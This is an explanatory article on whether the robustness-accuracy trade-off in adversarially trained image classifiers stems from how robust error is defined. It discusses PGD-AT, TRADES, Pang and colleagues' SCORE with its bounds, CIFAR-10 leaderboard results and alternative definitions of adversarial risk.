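# Is the trade-off between robustness and accuracy an artifact of how robust error is defined?

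## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the losses used in training

The robustness–accuracy trade-off is the tendency of image classifiers to lose accuracy on ordinary images when developers train them to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image an adversarial example. Someone who can compute how a network's output responds to each pixel can usually find a perturbation that makes a right answer wrong but is too faint for a person to notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the field its standard defence. The paper was motivated by systems that someone may want to fool, such as autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection.

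The defence partly works, but it reduces accuracy. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argued that much of this drop comes from how the field defines robust error, and that a proper definition would reconcile robustness with accuracy. Other researchers think the drop is unavoidable or attribute it to too little data. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what researchers count as errors and what they minimise in training, which differ.

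### What the attacker may change

Most of the evidence concerns CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. The attacker may usually change each value by at most 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range. Papers write this limit as $\epsilon = 8/255$ and call it an $\ell_\infty$ limit because it caps the largest change to any single value, not the total change, so the attacker can alter all 3,072 values at once.

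The perturbation set $B(x)$ contains every image that the attacker may substitute for the image $x$, including $x$ itself. Mądry and colleagues used a set of this kind to approximate the images that look the same as $x$ to a person, and noted that better notions of similarity had yet to be developed.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation, so one successful perturbation anywhere in $B(x)$ makes the image count as an error. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy. Researchers cannot test every member of $B(x)$, so they estimate robust accuracy by running the strongest attacks they can against the network. The estimate is an upper bound, which a stronger attack can lower but not raise.

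### Labels, probabilities and surrogate losses

If 80% of the images that look exactly like a certain blurred photograph show cats and 20% show dogs, the conditional label distribution $p_d(y|x)$ at that photograph is (0.8, 0.2), and the hard label, the most probable one, is "cat". The Bayes classifier always outputs the true hard label. It has the highest possible clean accuracy, but it still gets this kind of photograph wrong one time in five. Nobody knows $p_d$ for real photographs, because the data set supplies one label per image and no probabilities.

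A network with weights $\theta$ also produces a distribution, $p_\theta(y|x)$, and its decision is the label with the highest probability. Clean and robust accuracy depend only on these decisions. Each equals one minus a 0-1 error, which counts a wrong decision as 1 and a right one as 0, regardless of the network's confidence.

The 0-1 error is a poor training target. A slight change to the weights usually changes no decisions, so the error does not indicate which way to adjust them. Minimising it is also NP-hard in general (computationally intractable, as far as anyone knows), even with no attacker. Developers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function of the predicted probabilities. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the observed label. Averaged over the labels that an image might carry, cross-entropy equals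 the KL divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one plus a constant that does not depend on the network, so minimising either minimises the other.

The KL divergence of a distribution $Q$ from a distribution $P$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

For the blurred photograph, $P$ is (0.8, 0.2). If the network predicts (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.4)$, or about 0.092. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.105, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

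If the network is overconfident and predicts (0.99, 0.01), it still correctly decides "cat", but the divergence rises to 0.429. A network that predicts (0.45, 0.55) wrongly decides "dog", but its divergence is only 0.258. On a single image, a surrogate loss can therefore be lower for a wrong decision than for a right one.

In ordinary training, with plenty of data and a flexible network, using a surrogate loss does no harm. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and the network then makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier. Statisticians call a surrogate with this property "calibrated". The guarantee applies to a loss computed on one input at a time, and much of the later argument is about whether it still holds when an attacker picks the worst input from a set.

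Evaluators score robust accuracy by comparing the model's decision at a perturbed image with the label of the original, which is fair only if the true hard label is the same everywhere in $B(x)$. Pang and colleagues accept this assumption, called hard-label invariance, as reasonable. The true probabilities can still vary within $B(x)$. They could well be (0.8, 0.2) at $x$ and (0.7, 0.3) at a neighbouring image, with the hard label "cat" at both.

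### The two standard training objectives

Standard training minimises the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x))$ over images. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbed image on which the network does worst. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that image. The label $y$ belongs to $x$ and stays fixed while the attacker moves $x'$ around.

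They searched with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in $B(x)$, shifts every colour value in the direction that raises the loss, moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and repeats. For CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of size 2 during training. This kind of training is called PGD-AT, where AT stands for adversarial training.

A handful of such steps may not find anything close to the true maximum. They tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. They conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

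Pang and colleagues write the same objective with KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{Madry}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_d(x)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big].$$

This is the conventional robust error. It is lowest when the network predicts the centre's true label distribution at every point of $B(x)$. They show that the two forms are equivalent for gradient-based training.

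The other common objective starts from a piece of bookkeeping. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, observed that an image can count against robust accuracy in two ways. The network may get it wrong before anyone has touched it, or the network may get it right while some allowed perturbation pushes it across the decision boundary, the line at which the answer changes. No image falls into both groups, so the 0-1 errors add up:

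$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is one minus clean accuracy, and the boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of images that a network classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under one. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Its robust error of 54.2% is therefore the sum of 12.7 points of natural error and 41.5 points of boundary error.

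The resulting objective, TRADES, has a term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{x'\in B(x)} L\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x),\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big].$$

The left term rewards correct predictions on unperturbed images. The right term, where $L$ is usually KL divergence in practice, rewards a network for giving the same prediction throughout $B(x)$, whether or not that prediction is right. It does not use the label $y$, so developers can compute it on unlabelled images. A network that returned identical probabilities for every image would make this term zero but would be useless as a classifier.

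The weight $\beta$ (written $1/\lambda$ in the original) sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues measured its effect. On CIFAR-10, with a fairly small network called ResNet-18, $\beta = 0.1$ gave 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% robust accuracy under a PGD attack. Raising $\beta$ to 1 gave 87.01% and 44.68%, and raising it to 5 gave 81.72% and 50.64%. Towards the end of that range, each further point of robust accuracy came with a loss of about a point or more of clean accuracy. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, the same increase in $\beta$ lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. They took the CIFAR-10 results as confirming a real conflict between the two kinds of accuracy, which they had also built into a toy example.

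PGD-AT and TRADES both compare the prediction at $x'$ with a target fixed at $x$. PGD-AT uses the label, and TRADES uses the network's own prediction at $x$.

### The size of the gap

In the slides for their 2022 conference talk, Pang and colleagues gave rounded figures of about 95% clean and 0% robust accuracy for standard training, and about 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy for adversarial training. People use "the gap" to mean either the ten points of clean accuracy lost with adversarial training, which is the trade-off itself, or the 35-point difference between the adversarially trained network's clean and robust accuracy. An explanation of one does not necessarily explain the other.

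Robust accuracies are comparable only if they are measured with the same attack, and since about 2020 that has mostly been AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each test image, including modified versions of PGD and a black-box attack that doesn't need the network's gradients, and it has no settings for the evaluator to tune. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

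Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. The larger network that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES had 56.61% robust accuracy under their own PGD test and 53.08% under AutoAttack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has reliably demonstrated, whether with AutoAttack or with an attack tailored to the particular defence. RobustBench also turns away networks that behave randomly, that give attackers no usable gradient or that run an optimisation loop when classifying, since such defences often only obstruct the attack without making the network much more robust. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 table for the 8/255 budget included these entries:

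| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD-AT, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| TRADES with a changed loss, Pang and colleagues | 89.01% | 63.35% |
| Leading entry, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading model, a very large network, on 300 million synthetic images with the ordinary TRADES objective at $\beta = 5$. The second-ranked model is a modified version of the same network. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, higher than the leader's, but a tailored attack lowered it to 73.10%. The next three models all have clean accuracy a little over 93% and robust accuracy between 70% and 72%.

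The loss alone may not explain the differences between rows of the table. Pang and colleagues used a different loss but also trained their network on a million synthetic images, and network sizes vary from row to row.

The leader's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the standard network, but this comparison understates the trade-off proper. The standard network is much smaller, and Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture and still finds a substantial clean-accuracy penalty. In October 2026, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) still called the trade-off persistent in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*. The leader's robust accuracy is also still 20 points below its own clean accuracy.

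Researchers explain the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in three ways. Pang and colleagues attribute it to the conventional definition of robust error, which holds the label distribution of $x$ fixed across $B(x)$. They propose replacing it with SCORE, which compares each prediction with the true distribution at the same perturbed input. Others argue that the trade-off is inherent because, for some kinds of data, the most accurate classifier is not the most robust one, regardless of the training loss. A third group argues that the two goals are compatible in principle, but networks fall short because the training data are too few or the models too limited to fit a function that is both accurate and robust.

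## The case that the definition creates the conflict

In ordinary training, the network with the lowest possible loss outputs the true label probabilities $p_d(y|x)$ for every image. Pang and colleagues noticed that in adversarial training, the predictions that minimise the conventional robust error generally differ from these probabilities. Even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, training would not recover the true probabilities. They call this a paradox, because supervised learning assumes that the true probabilities are the best predictions, and they suppose that it is one of the essential reasons for the trade-off.

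### The paradox with two inputs

Pang and colleagues say that the minimiser is hard to write down even for toy distributions, but with only two inputs it can be written in a few lines.

Suppose inputs A and B are equally common, and an attacker may replace either with the other. The label is 0 or 1, and the true probability of class 1 is 0.9 at A and 0.6 at B. Consider a model that predicts exactly these probabilities. When the original input is A, the attacker moves to B, where the model predicts 0.6. The conventional error compares this prediction with the true probability at A, 0.9, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.226 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). When the original input is B, the attacker moves to A, and the divergence of the prediction, 0.9, from the true probability at B, 0.6, is about 0.311 nats. The true model's robust error is the average, about 0.269 nats.

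A model that predicts 0.75 at both inputs is wrong at both, but the attacker gains nothing by moving between them. Its divergence is about 0.072 when the original input is A and 0.054 when it is B, an average of about 0.063, which is less than a quarter of the true model's error.

Predicting 0.75 at both A and B is the only way to minimize the robust error. The attacker can present A every time, so the robust error is at least the average divergence of the model's prediction at A from the two targets, 0.9 and 0.6. That average is smallest when the prediction is the mean of the targets, 0.75. The same argument applies to the prediction at B.

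Mądry and colleagues wrote their objective with observed labels instead of probabilities, but it has the same minimum. The attacker presents whichever input has the lower predicted probability of class 1 if the image is labelled 1, and whichever has the higher if it is labelled 0. Any difference between the two predictions therefore helps only the attacker, and the best shared prediction is again 0.75.

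The paradox depends on the true probabilities changing within the perturbation set. If every image in $B(x)$ certainly shows a cat, the true distribution has zero conventional error and nothing is wrong with the definition. Mądry and colleagues had roughly this situation in mind, since they wanted a set of images that look alike. How much the definition distorts training on real photographs depends on how much the true probabilities vary within the perturbation set, which nobody knows.

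Pang and colleagues argue that the 0-1 error requires only that the predicted label stay the same, and that developers accidentally required the whole probability distribution to stay the same when they replaced this error with a loss on probabilities. They call the stronger requirement "an overcorrection towards smoothness".

They demonstrated the effect in one dimension. They drew 60,000 input–label pairs from a known distribution, allowed the attacker to move any input by up to 1, and trained a small network with two hidden layers for 500 steps, enough for it to converge. With the conventional robust error, the network's predicted curve still differed from the true one. A shortage of data does not explain the discrepancy, since 60,000 samples are ample for a one-dimensional problem.

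### The self-consistent robust error

The proposed replacement changes one symbol in the formula. SCORE, the self-consistent robust error, is

$$R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_d(x)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big].$$

The target is now the true distribution at the perturbed input $x'$, whereas the conventional error uses the true distribution at $x$. The attacker still searches $B(x)$ for the point where the network does worst, but that is now the point $x'$ where the network's prediction is farthest from the true distribution at $x'$.

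The true distribution has a SCORE of zero, and any other model with a SCORE of zero must agree with it throughout every perturbation set. In the two-point example, SCORE is zero only for predictions of 0.9 at A and 0.6 at B. The model that predicts 0.75 at both, which minimised the conventional error, has a SCORE of about 0.072.

Pang and colleagues describe the change as a move from local invariance, where the predicted distribution must be constant over $B(x)$, to local equivariance, where it must change over $B(x)$ exactly as the true distribution does. The second term can mislead, because equivariance in machine learning usually refers to a group of symmetries such as rotations or shifts, so that rotating the input changes the output according to a fixed rule. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2022) uses the term in this sense. It enforces equivariance on attacked images at test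 time, after earlier work had found that training for it reduced adversarial robustness. SCORE involves no symmetry group and no known rule for how the output should change.

In the one-dimensional demonstration, a network trained with SCORE came close to the true curve, and Pang and colleagues attribute the small remaining difference to the network's limited capacity. They then repeated the experiment with 6 training pairs to simulate scarce data, comparing ordinary training, the conventional robust error and SCORE. They argue that SCORE made the best use of the few samples. With SCORE, each sample constrains the predictions over a whole interval, as in conventional adversarial training, but does not pull them toward the wrong target.

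The six-pair result makes SCORE look better than it is, however. Computing the loss at a perturbed input requires the true probability there, which was available only because the true curve was known. A network trained with SCORE on 6 pairs therefore gets information about the true probability at many other points. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that this information is not available in practice.

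### Why developers cannot minimise SCORE directly

For the conventional error, the gradient that guides the attacker is easy to compute, because the target does not depend on $x'$ and backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing a network's gradients, gives the rest. For SCORE the target moves along with the image. The gradient that the attacker needs is

$$\sum_y p_d(y|x)\Big[-\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y|x) + \nabla_x\log p_d(y|x)\,\big(\log p_d(y|x)-\log p_\theta(y|x)\big)\Big].$$

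The network provides $\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y|x)$, but a dataset of labelled photographs does not contain $\nabla_x\log p_d(y|x)$, which describes how the true label probabilities change as the pixels change. Even if the developer had the worst perturbed image, the network would still need the true label probabilities at that image as its target, and the dataset does not contain those either.

Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the missing gradient. By Bayes' rule, it is the gradient along which an image becomes more typical of class $y$, minus the gradient along which it becomes more typical of the data as a whole. Generative models can learn both from examples. Statisticians call such gradients "scores" and learn them by score matching. Pang and colleagues trained a score network that could generate high-quality images, but its gradient estimates were too noisy when they used them to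 train a classifier. They did not pursue the method further, though they still call it a promising and principled way to optimise SCORE.

### Bounds on SCORE

They turned instead to a loss that developers can compute and proved that it limits how large SCORE can be. The proof doesn't work for KL divergence, so they replaced it with a true distance $D$ between distributions: one that is symmetric, is zero only for identical distributions and obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Three averages matter:

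$$M = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p_d(\cdot|x),\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big],\quad S = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p_d(\cdot|x'),\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big],\quad C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p_d(\cdot|x),\,p_d(\cdot|x')\big)\Big].$$

$M$ is the conventional robust error measured with $D$, and $S$ is SCORE measured with $D$. $C$ is a property of the data alone: it measures how far the true distribution moves within the perturbation set. Theorem 1 is

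$$|M - C| \;\le\; S \;\le\; M + C.$$

The proof applies the triangle inequality to the true distribution at an input $x$, the true distribution at a perturbed input $x'$, and the predicted distribution at $x'$. The distance between any two of these is at most the sum of the other two distances. This still holds after taking the maximum over $x'$ and averaging over $x$, because the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. Each of $M$, $S$ and $C$ is therefore at most the sum of the other two. The upper bound is $S \le M + C$, and the lower bound follows from $M \le S + C$ and $C \le S + M$.

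The theorem is easy to check in the two-point example. Let $D$ be the absolute difference in the probability of class 1. The true probabilities at A and B differ by 0.3, so $C = 0.3$.

| Prediction at A | Prediction at B | Conventional error $M$ | SCORE $S$ | Range that Theorem 1 allows for $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 to 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
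| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 to 0.60 |

If a network starts from the truth and keeps lowering its conventional error, its outputs at the two inputs move from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.75 at both. The conventional error falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and SCORE rises from 0 to 0.15. Below $C$, lowering $M$ further raises the minimum possible $S$ by the same amount.

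Pang and colleagues use the upper bound to justify minimising $M$. Nobody can compute $S$, but developers can lower $M$, and because $C$ doesn't depend on the network, doing so lowers the upper bound on $S$. Pang and colleagues compare this to the common practice in generative modelling of optimising a bound when the quantity itself can't be computed. The justification is limited, though, because even at $M = 0$ the bound would be no lower than $C$. They expect $C$ to be larger for more complex datasets and acknowledge that nobody can compute it precisely for real ones.

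The lower bound supports the claim that training can go too far. A perfect SCORE requires $M = C$, so a network with $M$ below $C$ is smoother than the truth and can't achieve one. In another one-dimensional demonstration, which used the $\ell_2$ distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), $C$ was about 0.12. The conventional error and SCORE fell together for roughly the first 100 training steps, but SCORE began to rise once the conventional error dropped below 0.12.

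Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee that turning point. In the table, a network that starts at 0.45 for both inputs has $M = C$. If it then moves up to 0.75 at both, $M$ falls well below $C$, but SCORE also falls, from 0.45 to 0.15. The theorem gives a lower bound on SCORE, and a network far above that bound can keep improving. Both a perfect model and the worst one in the table can have an $M$ of 0.3, so the conventional error alone is a poor guide to SCORE unless it is far from $C$.

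### Squared error and TRADES

KL divergence contains a logarithm, so its gradient is large on examples where the network gives the right label a low probability. Training therefore concentrates on what the network has not yet learned. Plain distances lack this emphasis, and Pang and colleagues found that they did not work well as training losses in practice.

Theorem 2 extends the result to losses that increase faster. Take any increasing convex function $\phi$ (one that curves upwards), such as squaring, and apply it to the distance. Then

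$$|S - C| \;\le\; \phi^{-1}\big(M_\phi\big),$$

where $M_\phi$ is the conventional robust error computed with $\phi(D)$ in place of $D$. The proof adds two steps to Theorem 1. The triangle argument already gives $|S - C| \le M$. Because $\phi$ is increasing, the attacker's worst point is the same for $D$ and for $\phi(D)$, and because $\phi$ is convex, Jensen's inequality (the function of an average is at most the average of the function) gives $\phi(M) \le M_\phi$. Squared error is the square of the $\ell_2$ distance, so the theorem covers it. It also covers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL whose square root is a distance. Pang and colleagues chose squared error for their main experiments, where it improved on KL divergence.

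The theorem permits squared error but doesn't make it equivalent to SCORE. In PGD-AT, the squared-error loss still compares the prediction at $x'$ with the label at $x$. In the two-point example, this loss is lowest at 0.75 for both inputs, as KL divergence is, because the mean minimises both. Replacing KL divergence with squared error in PGD-AT therefore doesn't remove the paradox.

Nor does KL divergence lack a guarantee of this kind. Pinsker's inequality says that half the squared $\ell_1$ distance (the sum of absolute differences) is at most the KL divergence, and from it Pang and colleagues derive

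$$|S_{\ell_1} - C_{\ell_1}| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,R_{\text{Madry}}},$$

where $R_{\text{Madry}}$ is the ordinary KL-based error. The advantage of a squared distance is that its bound is tighter. For the model that predicts 0.75 at both inputs, the left side is 0.30 on the $\ell_1$ scale. The squared $\ell_1$ distance gives a bound of exactly 0.30, and KL divergence gives about 0.36. Any larger advantage of squared error has to come from how networks behave in training, which the theorems do not address.

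Theorem 3 concerns TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's own prediction. For any distance $D$ and any weight $\beta \ge 1$,

$$M \;\le\; R_{\text{TRADES}} \;\le\; (1+2\beta)\,M.$$

Both halves again follow from the triangle inequality. The distance from the truth at $x$ to the prediction at $x'$ is at most the clean error at $x$ plus the change in prediction between $x$ and $x'$. TRADES adds these two terms, with a weight of at least 1 on the second. Conversely, the change in prediction is at most the sum of the two predictions' distances from the truth at $x$. Neither distance exceeds the conventional error at $x$, because $x$ itself belongs to $B(x)$.

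Pang and colleagues overstate the link between the two objectives when they call them equivalent and conclude that what holds for one holds similarly for the other. With $\beta = 6$, the value in their basic experiments, the upper bound is 13 times the lower one. The theorem therefore allows the model with the lowest TRADES loss to have a conventional error up to 13 times the minimum. It guarantees that the two objectives share their best models only when the lowest possible error is zero, which requires that the true distribution not vary within the perturbation sets.

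Such a difference occurs with squared error, although Theorem 3 does not cover that case. In the two-point example, PGD-AT predicts 0.75 at both inputs whatever its settings, whereas TRADES with $\beta = 1$ predicts 0.78 at A and 0.72 at B. At $\beta = 6$ the TRADES predictions are about 0.756 and 0.744, and as $\beta$ approaches zero they approach the true 0.9 and 0.6. TRADES therefore allows some of the variation that the conventional error suppresses, and $\beta$ determines how much.

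Pang and colleagues also used SCORE to explain two known oddities of adversarial training. The first is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images gets worse after a certain point unless training stops early. On their account, the conventional error has by then fallen below the level that the true probabilities would give, and the network has become too smooth. The second is that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks show recognisable shapes, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. For small perturbations, they show that SCORE in the $\ell_1$ distance is approximately the ordinary error plus a penalty on the mismatch between the input gradients of the predicted and true probabilities. A network that lowers SCORE should therefore acquire gradients that follow the content of the image. They do not call either explanation conclusive, and robust overfitting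 has other candidate causes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to the surrogate loss, an upper bound on the classification error. An attacker who maximises this bound may never cause a misclassification, so training on the resulting images need not improve robustness.

### The same mismatch as label noise

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, had already found the same mismatch by looking at the labels. If the perturbation makes an image more ambiguous, the label copied from the original is wrong more often than a clean photograph's label. They call this label noise, the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one.

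Small shifts in the true class probabilities can make many training labels wrong. In their example, every clean image certainly belongs to its class, and the perturbation lowers the true probability of that class to 90%, so about 10% of the labels in the perturbed training set are wrong. In the two-point example, an attacker who always turns A into B gives B labels that are class 1 90% of the time, although the true rate at B is 60%, so at least 30% of those labels are wrong. This 30% is the $C = 0.3$ in Theorem 1. Dong and colleagues measure the mismatch at the point that the attacker picks, and Pang and colleagues take the largest mismatch in the set.

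Dong and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the mismatch for an attacker who knows the true probabilities and takes a single step of length $\epsilon$ that lowers the probability of the assigned label. Writing $f(x)_y$ for the true probability of that label at $x$, they show that the total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of labels) between the true distributions before and after the step is at least

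$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\big(1-f(x)_y\big)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M.$$

$L$ limits how steeply the probability changes, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are its smallest and largest curvatures near $x$. The first term grows with the attacker's budget and with the ambiguity of the clean image, and vanishes when the clean label is certain. This fits the paper's interpretation of earlier experiments, in which robust overfitting disappeared at small budgets or on clearly recognisable images. But the result requires $\sigma_m$ to be positive, so the true probability must curve upwards in every direction around the image. That is a strong condition for a function of 3,072 colour values, and nobody knows whether real photographs meet it.

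Their experiment is more persuasive. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once each using an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on the fixed images without an attacker. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual limit, the new network overfitted badly. It did not overfit when trained on the unperturbed images or on images with random Gaussian noise. The noise had a radius of up to 80/255, which they chose to make the test error comparable. Random noise makes images harder to classify without pushing them towards another class, so the comparison fits the label-noise account. The experiment doesn't prove that account, because nobody measured the true label probabilities of the perturbed images, and adversarial perturbations differ from random noise in other ways.

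A second finding supports the same conclusion. In ordinary training, test error sometimes rises and then falls again if training continues long enough, and researchers have often needed a lot of label noise to produce this pattern. Dong and colleagues ran adversarial training far longer than usual and saw the pattern in a fairly large network, whose robust test error fell again after 1,000 passes through the data.

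Unlike Pang and colleagues, who changed the loss, Dong and colleagues changed the labels. They take the probabilities that an adversarially trained network predicts for each perturbed image, adjust them, and use them as the image's label, arguing that such a network approximates the true distribution. In the two-point example, the adversarially trained network predicts 0.75 at B, which is closer to the true 0.6 than the 0.9 copied from A. This suggests that the method could help, but the label is still wrong because the network that supplies it has already learned the smoothed distribution.

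### The 0-1 version and the hard-label assumption

A new definition of robust error might have called for a new test, but Pang and colleagues argue that it does not. Let $\mathcal{Y}_\theta(x)$ be the network's decision and $\mathcal{Y}_d(x)$ the true hard label. The conventional and the self-consistent 0-1 errors are

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\big(\mathcal{Y}_\theta(x')\neq \mathcal{Y}_d(x)\big)\Big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\big(\mathcal{Y}_\theta(x')\neq \mathcal{Y}_d(x')\big)\Big],$$

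where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the hard label is the same everywhere in $B(x)$, then $\mathcal{Y}_d(x') = \mathcal{Y}_d(x)$ and the two expressions are identical. The true distribution has zero error on both, so a network that learned it would be as accurate and as robust as possible. Pang and colleagues therefore kept the usual evaluation with AutoAttack.

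Real test sets contain one observed label per image, not the hard label, and Zhang and colleagues define robust error with the observed label. The conclusion still holds. Under hard-label invariance, the Bayes classifier gives the same answer throughout $B(x)$, so an attacker cannot add to its mistakes and its robust error equals its clean error. No classifier has a lower clean error, and a classifier's robust error is never below its clean error, so the Bayes classifier minimizes both. In the two-point example, it answers class 1 at both inputs and is wrong 25% of the time, with or without an attacker. The model that predicts 0.75 everywhere makes the same decisions, so in this example the paradox distorts only probabilities. Whether it also changes decisions on richer data is a separate question.

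This argument depends entirely on hard-label invariance, which Pang and colleagues justify by noting that the field widely accepts it. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) separates two definitions of robustness that the assumption merges. A classifier can be robust because it is correct at every nearby input, or because its answer at every nearby input matches the correct answer for the original. The paper points out that if labels were constant around every point of a connected input space, they would be constant across the whole space, and there would be nothing to classify. The assumption can therefore hold only if there are gaps between the classes. With a budget of 8/255, any two photographs with different hard labels must differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, since otherwise some image would lie in both perturbation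 sets and need two hard labels. Where the assumption fails, the two definitions can give different 0-1 errors. An earlier redefinition by Suggala and colleagues handles this case by excluding perturbations that change the true label.

The same limit applies to another advantage that Pang and colleagues claim. They say that because SCORE no longer requires constant predictions, $B(x)$ need not be a small neighbourhood and could contain any images with a similar meaning. The true distribution would still have a SCORE of zero. But a larger set is more likely to contain images with different hard labels, and the usual test would then no longer agree with the 0-1 version of SCORE.

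Pang and colleagues also limit their claim: SCORE reconciles robustness and accuracy in expectation, that is, for a network trained on the entire data distribution. They accept that too little data can still produce a trade-off, which appears in their six-pair demonstration with both ordinary training and SCORE. They claim that as the training set grows, a network trained with SCORE will approach the true distribution, whereas one trained with the conventional error would still settle on the smoothed one.

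## Other definitions that leave out label-changing perturbations

SCORE keeps every perturbation in $B(x)$ and corrects the target at each one. Three years earlier, in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) had also attributed the trade-off to the definition of robust error, but they changed which perturbations count as attacks and kept the target probabilities the same. They were responding to work such as *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, in which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had proved for a simple kind of data that making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy. Suggala and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with people's ability to recognise images accurately without being fooled by small changes to them.

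They consider two images that lie within the attacker's budget of each other but belong to different classes. A classifier that labels both correctly must change its answer somewhere between them. The conventional definition counts that change as a weakness, so the most accurate classifier looks fragile. They reprinted MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from Sharif and colleagues, who had used small perturbations, some confined to 4.5% of the pixels, to change what the pictures show.

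### The reference classifier

Suggala and colleagues bring in a reference classifier $g$, whose answer counts as the truth at every input. For photographs it would be human vision. Writing $f(x)$ for the decision of the classifier under test, a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget is adversarial only if

$$f(x) = g(x),\qquad g(x+\delta) = g(x),\qquad f(x+\delta)\neq g(x).$$

So $f$ must be right to begin with, the perturbation must leave the true answer unchanged, and $f$ must then get it wrong. The middle condition is the new one. The adversarial risk is the share of inputs at which the attacker can find such a perturbation:

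$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon\\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)}} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq g(x)\big) - \mathbf{1}\big(f(x)\neq g(x)\big)\Big].$$

Because of the subtraction, an input that $f$ already gets wrong counts only towards the ordinary error $R(f)$. Training would minimise the sum $R(f) + \lambda R_{\text{adv}}(f)$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight on robustness. With $\lambda = 1$, the observed label in place of $g$, and no condition on $g(x+\delta)$, this sum equals the conventional robust 0-1 error.

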